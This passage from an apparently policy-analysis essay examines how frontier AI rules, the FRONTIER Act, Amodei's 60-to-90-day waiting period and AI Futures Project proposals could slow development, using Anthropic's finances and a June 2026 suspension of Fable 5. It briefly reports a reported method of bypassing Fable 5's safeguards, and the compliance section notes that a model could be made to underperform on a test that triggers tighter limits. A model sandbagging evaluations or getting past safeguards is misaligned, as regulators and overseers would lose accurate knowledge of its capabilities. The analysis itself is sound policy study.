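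Under these terms, a severe rule could raise a developer's cost of capital. If a ban on selling a major model made Anthropic miss the revenue conditions, the company would owe up to $1.7 billion more in annual interest on the full $42 billion. A reporting law would hardly affect revenue, so it should not trigger the higher rate.

Investors supplied a great deal of money at a time of political change. Anthropic sold its shares on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) lists possible tighter regulation after that election among investors' concerns. Even so, the company priced its shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78. The share sale and a private sale together raised about $107 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And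 FTSE Global Indexes*. The price fell below $83 within a week, so the buyers may have been too optimistic, but Anthropic had already raised the money.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most severe restriction on an American model in 2026 was an export control directive that Anthropic received by official letter on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models remained available.

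The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The only available account of the evidence is Anthropic's, and the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

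*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1 without explaining them. Customers had been without the models for up to 19 days. In the earlier example of a $3 billion model that earns its value evenly over 12 months, a 19-day interruption would cost about $160 million. The model would still be worth far more than the $1 billion it cost to train, so a developer that expected such an order would have no reason to postpone the training run.

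On June 12, however, Anthropic could not know that the order would last less than three weeks. A permanent order could have been severe enough to justify waiting, but this one followed no public timetable. A company can follow a bill through committees and plan for the vote, but this order came in a letter that took effect the day it arrived, which left no time to plan.

The ban on foreign employees was the part of the order most likely to slow development, because developers use their newest models in their own research. But Anthropic does not appear to have reported any change to a training run. It released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, but both were probably well advanced in June, so they are weak evidence about decisions made after the order. The company's contracts are better evidence, because it signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases, between the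 end of June and its October filing.

Until then the government had used export controls mainly to limit sales of chips and other hardware, as The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* points out. The order needed no new statute, so even a national law that overrode every state AI law would leave developers exposed to the same risk, unless Congress also limited how officials use export controls. For a developer worried about losing access to its market, such a limit could matter more than relief from state reporting duties.

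Other companies may have learned less from the episode. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government, which had placed it on a supply chain blacklist after the company reportedly refused to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A rival on better terms with the administration could reasonably have seen the order as Anthropic's problem, and even as a chance to win its customers.

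### Can share prices show what investors expect?

Two sharp movements in share prices seem to show how investors view a slowdown. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman and Musk agreed. Chip shares fell when American markets opened on Monday. Anthropic's shares rose on November 30 after Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model.

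Economists use an event study to measure the effect of news on a share price. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily prices. They then calculate the part of the day's movement that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. To attribute an abnormal return to the news, it has to be large compared with the share's ordinary daily variation, the news must be a surprise, and nothing else important should reach investors at the same time. Since a single day's result is easily distorted, researchers normally average over many similar events.

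Share prices on September 14 do not isolate investors' reaction to the threatened restrictions, because other market news came out around the same time. By mid-morning the main index of American chip shares was down almost 6 percent. But oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds had touched 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Over the weekend, news had also come out that OpenAI was postponing its share sale. All of these could lower the share price of a chip company that depends on borrowed money and heavy spending.

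The reports from that day also quoted share prices that were still changing, whereas an event study would at least use closing prices. Roytburg reported Meta up about 1.4 percent, while The Straits Times reported it down by more than 1.4 percent. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%* noted that some chip shares recovered part of their losses or turned positive during the session.

Even a perfect measurement of the fall in chip makers' shares would not isolate investors' reaction to regulation. Amodei and the others were mainly calling for companies to slow down, though some proposals involved government, and President Trump had already played down the danger. If the shares fell because investors expected developers to buy fewer chips voluntarily, the fall is almost no evidence of what investors thought of laws like SB 53.

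Alphabet and Microsoft shares rose that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large technology companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had. Share prices reflect expected profit, so they are an unreliable measure of expected AI progress. A rule that slowed every developer equally could save them all money and raise their share prices.

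On November 30 Anthropic's shares were up by 7 or 8 percent in the morning, the figure in many reports about Amodei's announcement. They closed up 15.86 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). There were several other possible reasons for the rise:

- The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy the shares.
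- Several banks published their first ratings of the company and advised clients to buy, as CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reported.
- The shares were recovering from a 26.5 percent fall just after the listing, and had already gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day.
- AI shares rose generally. Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026) reported a gain of more than 7 percent for Alphabet.

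Index buying does not always raise a share price. MSCI had announced the change more than a week earlier, so traders could have bought in advance. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined another index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). We therefore can't subtract a standard amount for index buying and attribute the rest to Amodei.

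Some of his news was already known, since Anthropic had disclosed in October a delay of more than a month. November 30 was also only the shares' seventh day of trading, so there was almost no history for estimating how much they normally moved. The reported prices imply that they had typically moved by nearly 7 percent or more a day. With so few earlier days for comparison, only a rise of about 20 percent or more would have been statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

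Tech Trenches acknowledges that index buying hides the essay's effect on the price, but still concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. The price cannot support that conclusion, because investors might have thought the delay would cost Anthropic 2 percent of its value and the index buying could have hidden the loss.

A modest bill's effect on share prices would be far harder to detect than that of either announcement. If the bill cost Anthropic $50 million a year forever, the present value of that cost, discounted at 10 percent, would be $500 million, or about 0.03 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion value at its listing price. No event study could detect an effect that small in a share price that moves several percent on an ordinary day. Share prices might show how investors view a ban, if legislators unexpectedly revived or rejected one on a day with little other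 news.

### Different warnings for different audiences

Developers describe the same risks differently to legislators and investors because they want different things from each group. A company that opposes a bill has a reason to tell legislators that the bill will cause long delays, and rarely suffers if the prediction proves wrong. A company with an expensive safety programme may gain if the bill burdens its rivals, as Anthropic might have under SB 1047.

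A company selling shares faces legal penalties for hiding a serious risk, but it also wants a high price. thezvi found that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly in its S-1 and treated controlling its models as an ordinary technical problem. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had publicly argued that the risks were serious enough for the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic also described its delay in pretraining differently to investors and to the public. It told investors that the delay could make it lose ground to competitors, and Amodei later told the public that it was an example of responsible development. Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic probably did delay something, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but nobody outside the company has seen the original schedule.

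During the June episode, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A few days earlier, it had called for the government to be able to block models that pose catastrophic risks. These positions are compatible if the company wanted officials to present evidence and follow a known procedure. But its prediction about the whole industry also helped its case for getting its own product back.

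Statements are more credible when they go against the speaker's interest, as when Anthropic told investors that safety work may slow it down. Actions are better evidence than statements. If a developer tells Congress that unsettled state laws make long-term investment impossible, legislators can ask why Anthropic signed hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts while those laws were changing. As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to publish quarterly accounts, so researchers can check whether its commitments fall after a new restriction is proposed or only its public statements change.

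## Which provisions would make a bill slow development noticeably?

A legal duty slows frontier development most when it stops work that the next model depends on. If a bill required a three-week official review before public release, each release would be delayed, but the developer could still build on the finished model during the review. Requiring the same review before internal use or the next training run could add three weeks to the development of every model generation.

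The table assumes that a generation takes 120 days, which is at the slow end of current practice. Developers have released new models every three to four months since reasoning models arrived, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*.

| Provision | What has to wait | Likely effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing, if staff write during testing | None |
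| Yearly audit | Nothing | None |
| Three-week approval before release | Customers | Releases three weeks late, with the pace unchanged |
| Three-week approval before training or internal use | The next model | Up to 15 percent slower |
| Compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days in each generation | The next model | Up to 33 to 43 percent slower |
| Moratorium | All covered training | Little or no progress in covered models while it lasts |

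Officials can also refuse approval, and then the delay has no fixed limit. A long wait before release would reduce a developer's revenue, leaving it less money for chips.

### The FRONTIER Act

One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines mostly light duties with a power to stop development. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to two House committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

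| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report no later than release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
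| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The licensed assessor must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder than checking whether the company followed its own plan. But the assessor has no veto, and the company has 14 days to answer its recommendations and can keep training in the meantime. The assessment alone should therefore cause no delay.

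The emergency powers are much more burdensome. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can come without warning if the danger is urgent enough. The company can ask for a hearing, but a court can consider only constitutional objections before there is a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it each time a new finding supports doing so. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

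A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore stop a model for 135 days. In the earlier example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion evenly over a year, the developer would lose $1.1 billion in revenue. One renewal would reduce the model's total revenue to about $1.15 billion, slightly more than it cost to train. A second would reduce it to $0.4 billion, and the developer would have lost money by training the model.

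Even then, the developer would have little reason to postpone training. If it saw a 5 percent chance of an order with two renewals, it should wait at most about four days to learn whether the order was coming. Since emergencies aren't scheduled, it would learn almost nothing in that time. It would do better to spend those days on extra tests that made an order less likely.

An order could be far more damaging than this example suggests because, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against a released model could stop its successor as well. A cautious developer might keep a separate stock of training data from older models, which would add work even if no order ever came.

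The bill would also remove some uncertainty by making these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the sudden directive against Fable 5 in June 2026, although officials could have given a different reason, such as access by foreigners. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) adds that the bill would override closely related state laws, and names the three in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would trade several sets of light duties, each subject to change, for one national set and a small chance of a long suspension.

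### Too few assessors

A light duty can become a serious obstacle if it depends on experts who are not available. Suppose a law requires a government test before release, the agency can test one model at a time, and each test takes three weeks. If models arrive at random, the average time a model spends in the queue is

S × u / (2(1 − u))

Here S is the length of a test and u is the share of time the testers are busy. The average wait before testing begins is about three and a half weeks with 12 models a year and 18 weeks with 16. A second testing team would cut the 18-week wait to less than a week, so a modest increase in the agency's budget could prevent most of the delay.

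Legislators can instead let a company release its model if the agency misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal of this kind, which would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The institute pointed out that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. With a deadline, a staff shortage would weaken the testing rather than delay the models.

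The FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage of assessors. Very large developers have a year to hire one after the government licenses the first assessor with room for a client. But that first licence starts the year for every such developer, even if the assessor can take only one. A company that failed to find an assessor would risk a court order to comply and a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The bill wouldn't automatically stop the company's training, so the shortage would slow development only if a court went beyond ordering compliance or the company chose to hold back.

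### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would directly affect the pace of development. He had moved towards stricter rules over several months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of politics, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for the most serious risks.

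Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles for a law covering only frontier companies:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
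- A much more capable new model could not help develop later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period is meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If a generation normally takes T days and a wait of w days stops all work on the next one, progress per year falls by the fraction w / (T + w). For a 120-day generation, a 60-day wait cuts annual progress by a third, and a 90-day wait cuts it by 43 percent.

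| Normal length of a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 6% slower | 20% slower | 27% slower |
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 45 days | 24% slower | 57% slower | 67% slower |

The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year. If a model generation normally takes 120 days, the longer waits would cut that to 8 to 9.3 points a year, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing the slowdown within a year. A 14-day wait would slow progress by 10 percent, which they would probably miss even after two years.

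The last row matters most for Amodei's purpose. Hyperdimensional suggests that automated research could bring noticeably better models every month or two. A 90-day wait that stopped all other work would allow only about four generations a year, however fast that work became. The rule would therefore constrain development most in the situation that worries Amodei.

### Why the real slowdown would be smaller

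Human researchers could keep working with older models during Amodei's wait. Suppose a new model makes research 1.9 times as fast as unaided work, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the previous model makes it 1.6 times as fast. In 60 days with the older model, researchers would do about as much as in 50 days with the new one. A 60-day wait would therefore delay each generation by nine or ten days and slow progress by 7 percent. A 90-day wait would slow it by 11 percent.

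If researchers had no help from AI during the wait, the figures would be 19 and 26 percent. The rule therefore slows progress more as the gap between successive models widens. If a new model made research ten times as fast and its predecessor made it four times as fast, a 60-day wait would slow progress by 23 percent.

The exemption for safety work could shrink the effect further, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A developer might also improve its models in many small steps, none of which produces a "much more capable" model. And a wait that begins when training ends would not stop a developer from using early versions of a model to help train it. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI said its researchers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training run and improve later versions.

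Rivals that the rule doesn't cover matter even more. Suppose the leading developer is 60 days ahead of a rival, and the rule permanently slows only the leader, by a third. The rival catches up after 180 days. From then on the frontier advances at the rival's full speed and stays 60 days behind its original path.

### Delays that developers chose

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the rule for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If older models can do most of the same work, the wait delays each generation by about two days and slows the pace by less than 2 percent.

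The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work fell short. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Outsiders probably could not detect a single delay of that length, but if it were added to every 120-day generation and no other work could be done in the meantime, it would slow progress by 26 percent.

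OpenAI's pause in August was shorter and covered only part of its training. The company stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from general release caused a different kind of delay. Most customers could not use the model, but the company had already trained it, and its own researchers could still use it.

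Outsiders could confirm that Mythos was not on general sale. The reported lengths of the two training delays come from the companies themselves, although Anthropic also disclosed its delay in its prospectus. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but that estimate does not verify the delay.

These examples suggest that a leading company can tolerate a six-week delay, at least once, but they don't show that the frontier slowed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was holding back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

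### Stronger limits from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the path to superintelligence, wants limits well beyond a modest bill. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, mainly through international agreement. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the United States acting alone, though its researchers call the ideas tentative.

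The simplest such provision is a temporary pause on training. The government could require companies to use all their computing to answer outside customers' requests, which would leave none for training. Companies would keep earning revenue, and the rule would be fairly simple to audit.

A second option would reserve 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. At least two thirds of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If nearly all of that served capabilities, the rule would cut the computing available for capabilities work to about a thirteenth. Even if total computing grew fourfold a year, the 5 percent share would take about 22 months to reach the original amount. Progress would slow by less than the cut in computing, because researchers would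 choose their experiments more carefully, but the slowdown would almost certainly be noticeable.

To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the project would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that cheated would then be paying for discoveries its competitors could use. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on their best models for fear of revealing how those models work. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it only if the work proved useful.

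An alternative rule would let companies use a model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. With 120-day generations, the models they used would be two or three generations old. Amodei's wait would keep the newest model out of research for only half to three quarters of a generation. The nine-month rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so the project hopes that people who doubt that self-improvement is dangerous might accept it.

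The fourth option limits risk directly. Assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set a maximum of 1 percent a month. Even at that limit, three companies running the risk independently would have a combined 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within about 17 months. The project chose the figure because it thinks the United States could not go much lower without losing its lead over China. A risk limit would let a company move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, but it would depend on estimates that nobody can test in advance.

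### Whom the limits would favour

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei wants to align AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker, he warns that companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out competitors.

The danger depends on which provision legislators choose. An approval system gives officials discretion, and large companies have more opportunity to influence them. The AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could abuse its risk limit more easily than a fixed share of computing applied to everyone. A compulsory wait for only the leading companies would tend to help the others catch up. The FRONTIER Act also exempts small companies from most of its duties, although critics have called the June draft it grew from a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would block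 state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### China

Chinese developers would be the most important rivals that an American rule wouldn't cover. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company slowed by a third and Chinese companies did not, even a lead of that size would disappear in 18 months to three years.

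The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models and discoveries. It puts the present lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. That implies China would progress at only a third to two thirds of its present speed. The estimate is the project's judgement, and a law that relied on it would need a way to loosen the limits if China advanced faster than estimated.

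### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count the chips used for a training run more easily than they can decide whether a model helped design its successor. An engineer might ask a restricted model to explain an error, then use the answer in the successor's code. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional opposed binding standards at that stage, partly from doubt that policymakers could design them well.

The AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside the companies, protecting whistleblowers and using AI systems to search the records. It admits that companies could still generate training data before a pause begins, or make a model underperform on a test that triggers tighter limits. Access is a more basic problem. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like an employee's but have withheld some of it to protect their trade secrets. A legal right of access would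 help, though auditors would still have to judge many ambiguous cases.

Thezvi considers Amodei's proposals on reporting and testing too weak, because the major companies already test their models and a test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Companies could also write harmless-looking risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. Amodei's plan does include a power to block models, but its effect depends largely on who would use it and what evidence would oblige them to act.

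Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They favour preparing now for a slowdown that may become necessary, using measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests trying out audits and a small safety share before imposing strict limits. A law funding such trials would barely slow development at first. Because it would make later limits easier to enforce, developers might reasonably think such limits more likely, but they would also know much better what the limits would require.
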